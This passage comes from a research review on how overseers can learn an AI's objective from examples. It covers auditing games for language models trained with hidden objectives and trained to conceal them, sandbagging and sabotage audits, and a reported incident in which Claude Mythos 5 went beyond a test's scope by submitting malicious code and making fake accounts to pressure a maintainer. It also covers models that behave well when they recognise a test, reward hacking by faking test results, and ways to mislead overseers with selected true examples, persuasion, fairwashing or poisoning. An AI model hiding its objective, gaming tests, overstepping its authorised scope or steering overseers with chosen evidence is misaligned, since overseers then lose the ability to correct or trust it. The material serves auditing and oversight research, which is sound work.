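In the study of formal rules, participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right (a difference of 0.09 standard deviations). Those familiar with formal methods were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Participants also preferred the English versions, although these did not make them more accurate.

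Other studies suggest the same. In the closed-loop teaching experiment, people's predictions improved but their ratings of their own understanding did not change significantly. In the study with the robot arm, five participants preferred watching the robot's motion and five preferred reading the name of the feature, even though watching often led people to the wrong feature. Ten of the 11 reinforcement learning practitioners said the conditions with a score best improved their understanding, but the experiment measured only their choices.

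### Using words and examples together

Words are most useful when the overseer does not know which features matter. If the delivery robot avoids weak radio signals, one sentence can tell the overseer something they would never work out from the fifteen maps. Listed weights work well when there are few of them and the AI plans reliably, and abstractions are better when a full list would be too much to take in. All of these require someone to know the actual objective and describe it honestly. They can also leave something out, as a selection of true examples can.

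Examples are the safer choice when nobody has a reliable description, as with many trained networks, or when the overseer cannot easily turn weights into predictions. Overseers can also use examples to check a description. If the robot's maker says that the penalty for mud is 7, the overseer can use that number to choose a test, such as the map with *d* = 6, where the robot should detour. If the robot crosses the mud instead, the overseer has reason to doubt the description.

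Siu and colleagues similarly recommend showing example runs alongside formal rules. They also suggest asking people which of several rules is valid, rather than asking them to approve a single one, to counter the tendency to say yes. Both ideas seem sensible for reward functions, but none of these experiments tested whether a description with examples prepares an overseer better than either alone.

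## What has been learned from language models with hidden objectives?

Auditors can often find objectives or habits that researchers have hidden in a language model, but no method yet finds them reliably. The best set of tools in the largest comparison so far succeeded in 58% of attempts. Results depend heavily on how the researchers trained the model. Some of the most useful evidence has come from training data and the model's internal activity.

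Several of the assumptions that made two maps enough for the delivery robot don't hold for language models. The overseer knew that the robot's objective involved steps and mud, but nobody has a short list of the features a language model's objective might involve. Researchers trained one model to add chocolate to recipes, a behavior few overseers would think to check for. A language model also picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a single answer is weak evidence of the model's objective.

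A language model's behaviour is also text, which somebody has to interpret. Two readers may disagree about whether a reply is flattering, whereas they would agree about whether a robot crossed the mud or went around it. The text can include the model's own account of its aims, which may be true, mistaken or a result of training.

To check whether an audit works, researchers need a model whose objective they already know. They therefore use auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

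### A model trained to exploit its judge

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025 and described it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Their model's hidden objective concerned reward models, which are AIs that score a language model's answers during training in place of a human judge. If a reward model has a bias, such as scoring longer answers higher, the language model can learn to exploit the bias instead of giving better answers.

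Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from a publicly available one, Llama 3.3 70B. The training had three stages:

1. The model read invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for needless decimal places or for film recommendations at the end of an answer.
2. Further training favoured answers that exploited these biases, except for five that the researchers held back.
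3. A last round of training taught the model not to reveal its objective under questioning.

The model exploited the five biases held back in the second stage, although training had never favoured answers that did so. This is why it makes sense to speak of an objective here. A version that had only learned to imitate high-scoring answers did not generalise in this way. An overseer who saw both versions only on the trained biases might have attributed the same list of habits to each, and would then have made wrong predictions about the first model. An overseer who understood that the first model was aiming for whatever reward models rate highly would have predicted the new habits too.

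Four human teams investigated the original model, and three of them found the objective. Sampling the model outside its usual role as an assistant revealed part of the objective. When Marks and colleagues had the model continue a text about an assistant with strange habits, 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about reward-model biases. At that rate, 20 independent samples have a 91% chance of including at least one revealing text. Asking the model to write the user's side of a conversation revealed something in only 1.2% of samples, so an auditor would need about 190 samples for a 90% chance.

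Neither technique worked on the fully trained replica, where the rates fell almost to zero. A technique that exposes one model's objective can therefore fail on another model with nearly the same objective. Sheshadri and colleagues did find a trace of the objective inside the replica using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret. One pattern was active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, recommended a film or encouraged the user to vote. It was also active on the training documents about biases. An overseer would want to know about a common cause behind such different habits, but the researchers already knew the objective when they looked. The pattern also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers are not sure that it would have helped a team that didn't know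 the objective.

Human teams can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Working alone, the agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it stuck to an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Success depended on the interpretability tools and the training data search. The search probably helped because the model had learned its objective from documents that explicitly described the biases, which few real training sets would do. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so its success rate may be lower on a model it was not tuned for.

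### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

One hidden objective is too few to show which auditing methods work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, some models slightly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others always praise researchers at Anthropic but give everyone else normal feedback.

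The four versions combined two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it. Some models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others from documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a blog post on the project that, before the training against confessions, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on conversations on about 9%. The stronger form of that training brought both rates down to 2% or less.

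An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model. At the end of each attempt it made ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. This standard is generous, since an overseer with ten guesses still has to find out which one is right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts that succeeded |
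|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with varied prompts from a helper AI | 58.0% |
| Having the model write users' messages, with a helper AI | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the reply, with a helper AI | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

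Most of the difference came from the helper, which produced many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results. Without the helper, the investigator tended to neglect its tools. For example, in two-thirds of the attempts where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did.

The models that praised Anthropic's researchers show why variety matters. They behaved normally with every other user, so ordinary questions almost never revealed the habit. But when a tool had these models write users' messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to try users from different companies, and it saw the difference. It succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one of the four versions of the model and in 14 of 16 on another.

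How a model was trained made as much difference as which tools the investigator used. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest kind of model, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessions. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessions, and no tool raised the success rate on these models more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary chat. Nobody knows which kind more closely resembles a future model with an objective its developers did not intend. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this narrow training may leave clearer traces than an objective that emerges gradually.

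### Evidence that auditors do not use

A tool can turn up good evidence without helping the investigator. AuditBench calls this the tool-to-agent gap. Some of the models faked success by writing the expected test answers into their programs. The sparse autoencoder picked out patterns related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Another model became steadily more excitable as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigator took it for ordinary flattery.

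Examples can also distract investigators. Those that read the Petri summaries asked the model about a third as many questions, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that other investigators rarely raised. They got better at spotting models that agree with users' mistakes (41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using chat alone) but worse at spotting models that withhold information to protect animals (37, compared with 60). Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, so summaries of them give a narrow picture of a model. The preschoolers in the toy experiments similarly explored less because they had seen a complete demonstration, although the investigator here was an AI and its reasons may have been quite different.

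A small audit at Anthropic suggests that a human reader can recover some of the information that summaries lose. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless ones. An automated auditor ran about 2,100 conversations with the models and wrote reports. Bowman, who did not know which models were saboteurs, then classified all five correctly in the two hours he was given. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

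The automated reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The program had almost always flagged individual incriminating conversations correctly, but this evidence was lost in the summary and averages because all five models occasionally misbehaved in unrelated ways. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations, including those marked as bizarre. An overseer may therefore learn more from reading a few well-chosen conversations than from seeing an accurate average.

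The saboteurs were easier to catch in one respect, because nobody had trained them to hide. Auditors lost a game against more determined opponents in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), where a team tried to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests of ability. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly accused the three normal ones, some of which had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still fewer than the 2.5 that coin flips would average. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and so few models cannot establish a detection rate.

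Training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to bring out the full ability of both underperforming models. It sometimes also improved models that were not deliberately underperforming, so it worked better as a remedy than as a test.

### How many examples would be enough?

None of these audits uses a teaching bound, which is a proven limit on how many examples an overseer needs. They report how often an auditor succeeded with certain tools, and those rates could change with the next model. Teaching theory starts from a stated class of possible objectives, and writing down that class is the hardest part for a language model's overseers.

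The AuditBench models show how much the class matters. Suppose an auditor had a list of the 14 behaviours and, for each, a prompt that brings it out half the time. Running each prompt five times would take 70 trials and leave a 3% chance of missing any given behaviour. The real investigator had no list, and even with the best tools and ten guesses it failed in 42% of attempts. The 70 trials would also be of little use for testing a new model, whose faults might not be among the 14.

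### Showing what a reward model favours

Chosen examples are more promising for teaching overseers about a reward model than about the language model trained with it. A reward model scores every answer, so an auditor can change an answer slightly and see exactly how the score changes. It is also one place where a wrong objective can start. In practice only comparisons between scores matter, because a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself and training uses the scores to decide which of two answers is better.

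Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, explain such a decision by showing what would and would not have reversed it. Their method starts with a question and two answers, one preferred by the reward model and one rejected. A language model then rewrites each answer along 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and length. It makes the preferred answer worse and the rejected one better, and leaves most of the wording alone. The reward model scores the new versions. If *r* is the score, *y*₊ the preferred answer and *y*₋ the rejected one, a rewritten version *y*₊′ reverses the decision when:

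*r*(*y*₊′) < *r*(*y*₋)

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for advice about school exams. Rewriting the preferred answer to be vague lowered its score but left it above the other answer's. Rewriting it to encourage cheating lowered its score below the other answer's and reversed the decision. Like the delivery robot's two teaching maps, these versions lie on either side of a switching point, and they suggest that in this case the reward model penalizes encouraging cheating more than vagueness.

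Because a single comparison may be untypical, Jiang and colleagues add up the results over many comparisons to measure how sensitive a reward model is to each attribute. They then show the comparisons that best match the overall pattern, which is a sensible safeguard against choosing striking but unusual examples. They tested the method on 150 comparisons from each of three datasets, with three fairly small reward models. They measured whether the rewritten answers were varied, stayed close to the originals, and included both some that reversed the reward model's preference and some that didn't. These measures describe the examples themselves, but an overseer would also want to know whether people who read the examples can predict the reward model's next decision.

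The list of attributes is the method's weak point. Chocolate is not among the 15, so a reward model that gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate could seem reasonable. The rewriting might add chocolate by accident, but the method would then count the result towards an attribute such as relevance. Jiang and colleagues say that users can change the list, but users would have to suspect chocolate before they thought to add it.

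Sparse autoencoders don't need a list because they extract patterns from the model itself. *SparseRM* (2025) looks for the patterns that best separate preferred answers from rejected ones. On a dataset about truthfulness, the paper links four of the top ten to judging whether a statement is correct. One is labeled "WRONG, untrue remarks" and another concerns negation or disagreement, and both fit that explanation. A third concerns jokes and pranks, which are less closely related. An overseer might also want to know about the other six patterns.

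*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model on such patterns and sorts them by whether they tend to occur with answers that people prefer. Among those that do, one concerns privacy, respect and responsible communication, and another concerns calculation and programming. There are far too many patterns for people to read through, so GPT-4o wrote a description of each from texts that activated it. Because these descriptions summarize chosen examples, they can mistake something the examples share for what activates the pattern. If most of the texts about privacy were also unusually polite, for instance, the pattern might really be about politeness. An auditor could check by scoring a polite answer about something else, which is another use for contrasting pairs.

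### Replaying an incident

After a language model does something alarming, an auditor can often rerun the situation with a detail changed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after an incident in July 2026. It had been testing whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access allowed and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

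The model had called the people it was attacking "personas" and said they were part of the simulation. If that belief explained the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the information the model had.

Long tasks made the editing easy because, when a transcript grows too long for a model to take in, the system replaces it with a summary from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the outside world's responses so that nobody could be harmed.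 Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

The edits changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four edits, it said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

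These results count against the idea that the model attacked because it was misinformed. The drop in attacks from every run to 12% of runs suggests that the model responded much more to an explicit prohibition than to facts about who would suffer. An overseer who had questioned the model but never watched it work would have expected it to stop long before the prohibition.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5), showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

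Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for its beliefs. It often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file wasn't evidence that the maintainer was an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found in the models' answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest mistakes would probably have supported the opposite conclusion at least some of the time. They call the pattern motivated reasoning and suspect that the motive is to finish the task, although they had no access to the training process that might have produced it.

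The researchers also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether the incident was a freak event.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
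| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same record, but their reasoning suggests they would respond differently if an attack became easier. GPT-5.5 might well attempt it, while Opus 5.5 would have no new reason to. An overseer could test this by removing the obstacles to an attack. Until someone does, the only evidence for the difference is what the models wrote while reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour.

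### When a model can tell that it is being tested

The low numbers in the table are hard to interpret because a model that can recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave differently in real use. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves in 1% of all the tests, it must misbehave in 10% of the ones it doesn't recognise, and its rate in real use could be closer to 10% than to 1%.

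Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the scenarios. Anthropic's later models, which attacked rarely or never, considered this far more often. When researchers asked the models afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified an alignment test 45% of the time, and the later models were much more likely to do so. The later models may therefore have attacked less because of better training, better recognition of tests, or both. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

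A model may also notice that its surroundings are fake without guessing that anyone is testing its alignment. This can make it look worse than it is, because an attack on an imaginary person harms nobody. GPT-6 Astra stated that the results it was getting were fabricated in 89% of its runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and fewer than 10% for the other models. AISI therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay of the incident. Its 32% in the table is also hard to interpret, although the attacks broke the rules of the task whether or not the targets existed.

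Some models say they are in a simulation when they are not, as Mythos 5 did in the original incident. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says that nothing is real.

The next generation of models may still recognise realistic tests, such as those of Souly and colleagues from April 2026, as tests. In October, AISI was still working to make its simulations realistic enough to include GPT-6 Astra in direct comparisons. The usual way to measure test awareness can also miss cases, because it counts what models write in their reasoning or say when asked, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

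### Models that teach users about themselves

A language model can hold a conversation, so it could in principle do the teaching itself. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that models should actively help people understand them. The model would work out what a user knows and where they are confused, choose its explanations accordingly and adjust them over several turns. The closed-loop lessons about the delivery robot did something similar with a particle filter and a fixed set of maps. A language model could also answer questions and explain a feature that the user had never heard of.

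The proposal's examples are hypothetical. In one, a chess program that can talk finds out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, and creates puzzles at the limit of the player's ability. In another, an AI that has studied a project's whole history of experiments, code and discussion tells its developers which patterns they have overlooked.

Evaluating such a teacher would be difficult because each conversation depends on the person's replies. No two users get the same lesson, so researchers can't easily repeat an experiment or change one part of it. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for users where possible, and still checking whether the lessons help people with a real task, such as finding a fault in a model faster.

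They also acknowledge that the method relies on a cooperative model and may be unsuitable where deception is a serious risk. An exchange with the replica of Marks's model illustrates this. A user asked why it had written a probability both as a percentage and as odds. Before its training in concealment, the model attributed this to biases in the reward models used to train it. Afterwards, it said that it found odds a helpful form. The second answer is friendly and plausible, but it would not help an overseer predict that the model adds chocolate to recipes.

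A model's answers can mislead people about its behaviour even when it doesn't intend to deceive them. Mythos 5 could correctly say that an attack would harm a real person, but a user who relied on that answer to predict the model's behaviour would have predicted it badly. Kim and colleagues suggest questioning a model while altering its internal activity, then comparing its explanation with the alteration's actual effects. They liken this to brain surgery on a patient who is awake and talking. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with evidence it doesn't control. The method is still only a proposal, however, and it would require access to the model's internals that most users will never have.

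## How can true examples give an overseer a false picture?

True examples give an overseer a false picture if they come from situations where an AI's actual objective and the intended one lead to the same action. The overseer is then wrong only about cases they weren't shown. How wrong they are depends partly on where they think the examples came from.

### Leaving a false objective standing

Suppose the delivery robot's maker shows the owner only two maps, *d* = 2 and *d* = 8. The robot detours on the first and crosses the mud on the second, as the owner wants. Three of the sixteen possible behaviours fit both routes, those in which the longest detour the robot will take is 2, 4 or 6 extra steps. The robot's actual limit is 2, but the owner wants 6.

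An exact learner discards only the behaviours that conflict with an example, and the robot's actual behaviour never conflicts with a true example. True examples can't make such a learner rule out the truth, but they can make it more confident of something false. Say the owner starts 50% sure that the robot behaves as intended, and spreads the other 50% evenly over the remaining fifteen behaviours.

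| Longest detour the robot will take | Belief before | Belief after *d* = 2 and *d* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps (intended) | 50% | 88% |
| 4 steps | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| 2 steps (actual) | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Any of the other thirteen | 43.3% | 0% |

The examples have also raised the owner's belief in the actual behaviour, by the same factor. The owner still considers the intended behaviour fifteen times as likely as the actual one, because both predict the two routes equally well. No set of true examples can raise that ratio, so the owner's confidence in the intended behaviour can never exceed 15/16, or 94%. The maker can't even reach 94%, because ruling out a limit of 4 would require showing *d* = 4, where the robot's route would reveal its actual behaviour. Showing all thirteen harmless maps would leave the owner at 88%, the same as after two maps.

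An owner who has never considered the true explanation has no such protection. In the case of the robot that avoids weak radio signals, true examples could make such an owner certain that it dislikes mud.

The protection also fails if the AI behaves partly at random, as language models do. Suppose a model breaks some rule in 30% of its runs. A developer who wants five clean transcripts will get them in about seven runs, all genuine. An overseer who mistakes them for five random runs will reason that a model that never breaks the rule would always produce five clean transcripts, while one that breaks it 30% of the time would do so only 17% of the time. The overseer will therefore raise the odds of the first model over the second by a factor of six. With ten clean transcripts, which take about fourteen runs, the factor is 35.

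### Reading an omission as good news

The owner in the table treated the two maps as if no one had selected them. A more trusting owner also draws a conclusion from the thirteen missing maps. Suppose this owner expects that a maker who knew of a wrong route would have shown it nine times out of ten. After the same two maps, this owner's confidence in the intended behaviour rises to 98.7% instead of 88%, and belief in the actual behaviour falls from 3.3% to 0.7%. That belief could not fall for the owner who drew no conclusion from the missing maps.

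The reasoning is sound if the maker is that forthcoming. Shafto and colleagues' model describes this kind of inference, which lets people learn from very few examples. But a maker who hides the wrong routes also benefits from it.

### Deceiving without lying

A man comes home from Las Vegas having won $2,000 at poker and lost $4,500 at other games. His wife asks whether he gambled. He could truthfully say that he won $2,000 at poker, which would leave her thinking he came out ahead. Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017), in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, gave 96 psychology students seven scenarios like this and asked which reply they would choose. The students chose the full truth 37% of the time, a misleading truth 37%, an uninformative reply 15%, and an outright lie 10%.

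People are more likely to suspect an evasive answer, which is obviously unhelpful, than a misleading truth, which appears cooperative. In a study for the doctoral thesis *Where the truth lies*, Ransom (2019) tested who falls for such truths by having 98 people play a treasure game. They saw four maps, each with a different shaded area, and only one was genuine. Another player had marked a few spots where treasure really lay. Some sets of spots fitted only the genuine map and some fitted all four. The misleading sets fitted the genuine map but looked much more like a false map whose smaller shaded area lay inside the genuine one.

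When participants believed that the spots came from a teammate, they mostly chose the false map. When they believed the spots came from an opponent, who could not lie but wanted to hide the answer, the ratio of false-map choices to genuine-map choices was one fifth as high. They seemed to pick at random among the maps that the spots had not ruled out, so their suspicion did not lead them to the genuine map.

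Trusting players also leaned towards the decoy when the spots fitted all four maps. Ransom attributes this to people favouring the smallest area that fits. Suppose a false map covers three squares, and the genuine one covers those three and three more. Two random spots from the false area are then four times as likely to land on any given pair of its squares as two random spots from the genuine area. With three spots, the factor is eight. Someone who expects a random sample from the whole area can therefore go wrong even without expecting any help.

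In the companion experiment, 76 people chose which spots to reveal. When they thought the other player expected help, they sent misleading spots about three times as often, relative to uninformative ones. Even then, most preferred uninformative spots. That was probably a mistake, because trusting players in the first experiment did worst with misleading spots. People also misled less when the misleading spots ruled out more of the false maps, as Ransom and colleagues found in an earlier version of the game. The robot's maker faces the same constraint, since every map that makes the intended behaviour look likelier may also bring the owner closer to the truth.

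Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2023), in *Inferring the truth from deception*, tested whether people notice such a sender without being warned. They ran two experiments with about 1,600 people, based on Shafto and colleagues' game, where learners guess a rectangle from a few points. With no information about who had chosen the points, only 5% of those facing a misleading source recognised it as unhelpful. In the second experiment, where they saw the true rectangle after every other round, the figure was 3%. When a cover story described the source in advance, more than 80% identified it correctly, but they still didn't know what to do about it and at best treated the points as random.

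In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026), people assumed that a source had good intentions unless they had explicit feedback, and even then they corrected only partly. People who had earlier served as the source themselves found this "helpful bias" especially hard to overcome when the examples were random. That complicates the idea that overseers would learn more from examples if they first practised choosing some.

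A warning about how examples were chosen may not help if it comes after the examples. In another of Ransom's experiments, people learned a made-up category from twelve examples. Those who heard in advance that a helpful teacher had picked the last eight drew the category more narrowly than those who found them by picking boxes at random. When the explanation came only after the examples, both groups drew it narrowly. Nobody in that experiment was trying to deceive. Participants also had to work from memory, so an overseer with the transcripts on file might do better. Still, it may not be enough for a company to disclose in an appendix how it chose its demonstrations.

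True statements can mislead suspicious people too. A speaker who expects not to be believed can deliberately deceive them by telling the truth. In *Who's the deceiver?*, Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini study this tactic with an economic game.

### Teaching towards a false target

Choosing examples to plant a false belief is the ordinary machine teaching problem with a different target. For data poisoning, where an attacker secretly alters what a machine learns from, Zhu and colleagues write the attacker's problem roughly as:

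choose δ to minimize distance(*L*(*D* + δ), target) + η × size(δ)

*D* is the original data, δ is the attacker's change to it and *L* is the learner. The last term keeps the change small, so that nobody notices. One of their examples is a spam filter that keeps adjusting to the mail it receives. An attacker who knows how it adjusts can send messages written to move its threshold until real spam gets through.

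The robot's maker can show only true routes but can still mislead the owner. The maker sets the intended penalty of 7 as the target, deletes every map on which the robot's route would reveal a different penalty, and runs a normal teaching algorithm on the rest. Without the deletions, the algorithm would return *d* = 6 and *d* = 8, the pair that certifies an aligned robot. With *d* = 4 and *d* = 6 deleted, it returns *d* = 2 and *d* = 8. The misleading pair differs from the proper test by only one map, and an owner who doesn't know which maps matter would find it hard to tell them apart.

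A robot could also mislead an overseer through its choice of movements. Ransom models a deceiver by making the exponent α negative in the formula for a helpful teacher, so that the sender prefers whatever makes the truth look less likely. The same change works for Ho and colleagues' formula for demonstrations. In their grid, a robot with something to hide would take the more ambiguous of the two routes to its goal. It would still reach that goal without extra steps, but an onlooker who had to decide halfway whether to stop it would probably guess the wrong goal.

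### Persuading someone who knows how the evidence was chosen

So far, the learner has misunderstood how the evidence was selected. In the best-known result on persuasion, the listener makes no mistake. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the facts, and a judge who wants the just verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases.

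The prosecutor can win more convictions with a less accurate investigation, one that incriminates all 30 of the guilty defendants out of 100 and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who sees an incriminating result correctly puts the chance of guilt at 50%, which is just enough to convict. So the judge convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty. The judge gets 70 verdicts right, the same number as if they had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence.

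A robot maker could do the same with a regulator who approves any robot that is at least 50% likely to be aligned. Suppose three of ten robots have the intended mud penalty of 7, three have a penalty of 3 and four have a penalty of 9. If the maker tests each one only on the map with *d* = 8, the four with a penalty of 9 take a wrong detour and fail. The other six pass, and the regulator approves them all, though three are misaligned. Testing on *d* = 6 as well would have cut the approvals to three.

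The result depends on strong assumptions. The prosecutor can design any investigation but must report its outcome honestly. The judge knows which investigation took place, starts from the same 30% and reasons perfectly. The judge's beliefs are therefore accurate and still average 30%, and the harm comes from evidence that is too coarse.

A maker who picks demonstrations after seeing the results has more freedom than this prosecutor. The robots with a penalty of 9 behave as the owner wants at *d* = 6, and those with a penalty of 3 do so at *d* = 8. The maker could therefore show a correct route for each of the ten robots, and the regulator would learn nothing from a correct route about whether a robot was aligned.

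### Explanations that make a model look fair

Companies that use complicated models sometimes explain them with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original's decisions. People usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of decisions on which it agrees with the original. Many surrogates can have nearly the same fidelity, so a company can look for one that also appears fair. Researchers call this fairwashing, and Hinns and colleagues summarise several studies of it.

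A company can hide discrimination with a surrogate that loses little fidelity to its model. Suppose a lender's model decides 1,000 loan applications. It refuses 40 women whom it would have approved if they were men, and decides the rest on income alone. A surrogate that uses only income matches the model on 96% of the applications and treats men and women alike. Anyone who checks a random decision will almost certainly find that the surrogate matches the model, because the two differ only on the 40 refusals a regulator would care about.

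Another method of fairwashing exploits how some explanation tools work. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, change details of an input and measure how the model's output changes. Many of the altered inputs look unlike any real applicant. A model can therefore discriminate against real applicants but treat the artificial ones fairly, so that the explanation accurately describes behaviour that real applicants never encounter. Similarly, a language model that can recognise tests might behave well only while being tested.

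### Answers trained to win approval

Misleading evidence can also arise without anyone choosing it. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually with a reward model based on people's judgments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affected people's ability to spot errors. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. For programs, the training reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests, which resembled the tests people wrote themselves.

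Training raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

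Some wrong answers came with invented quotations. Others quoted real passages from the story that happened to favour the wrong answer, and even evaluators who checked the quotations against the text had trouble catching these answers.

The programs are a closer parallel to the muddy maps. In one case, the trained model's code passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's code passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. The evaluator had chosen the tests freely and had seen true results. But training had favoured code that passes the sort of test people tend to write, so choosing their own examples doesn't protect overseers if the AI has learned from similar choices.

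When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people much less often. The researchers concluded that standard training can teach models to mislead even if no developer intends it.

That conclusion now looks less secure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it is unsurprising that it learned to sound convincing. In their own run of the original setup, the model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

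They then repeated the training with full stories and a newer model, using the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it fell from about 52% to 50%. The newer model accounts for part of the change, because the warning sign they were looking for, reward rising while accuracy fell, did not appear even when they cut the stories again. They retested only this one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. For the programs, where the cuts were milder, they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

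Wen and colleagues replied that many companies also have to shorten texts to save computing power. They said they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check. They defend the word "unintended" but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

The evaluators' verdicts still show that wrong answers can become more convincing without becoming more correct, but the study no longer shows how often ordinary training has this effect. The critics don't doubt that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. The models in the experiment had about seven billion parameters and are far behind current ones, so the percentages are of historical interest.

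### Accident or design?

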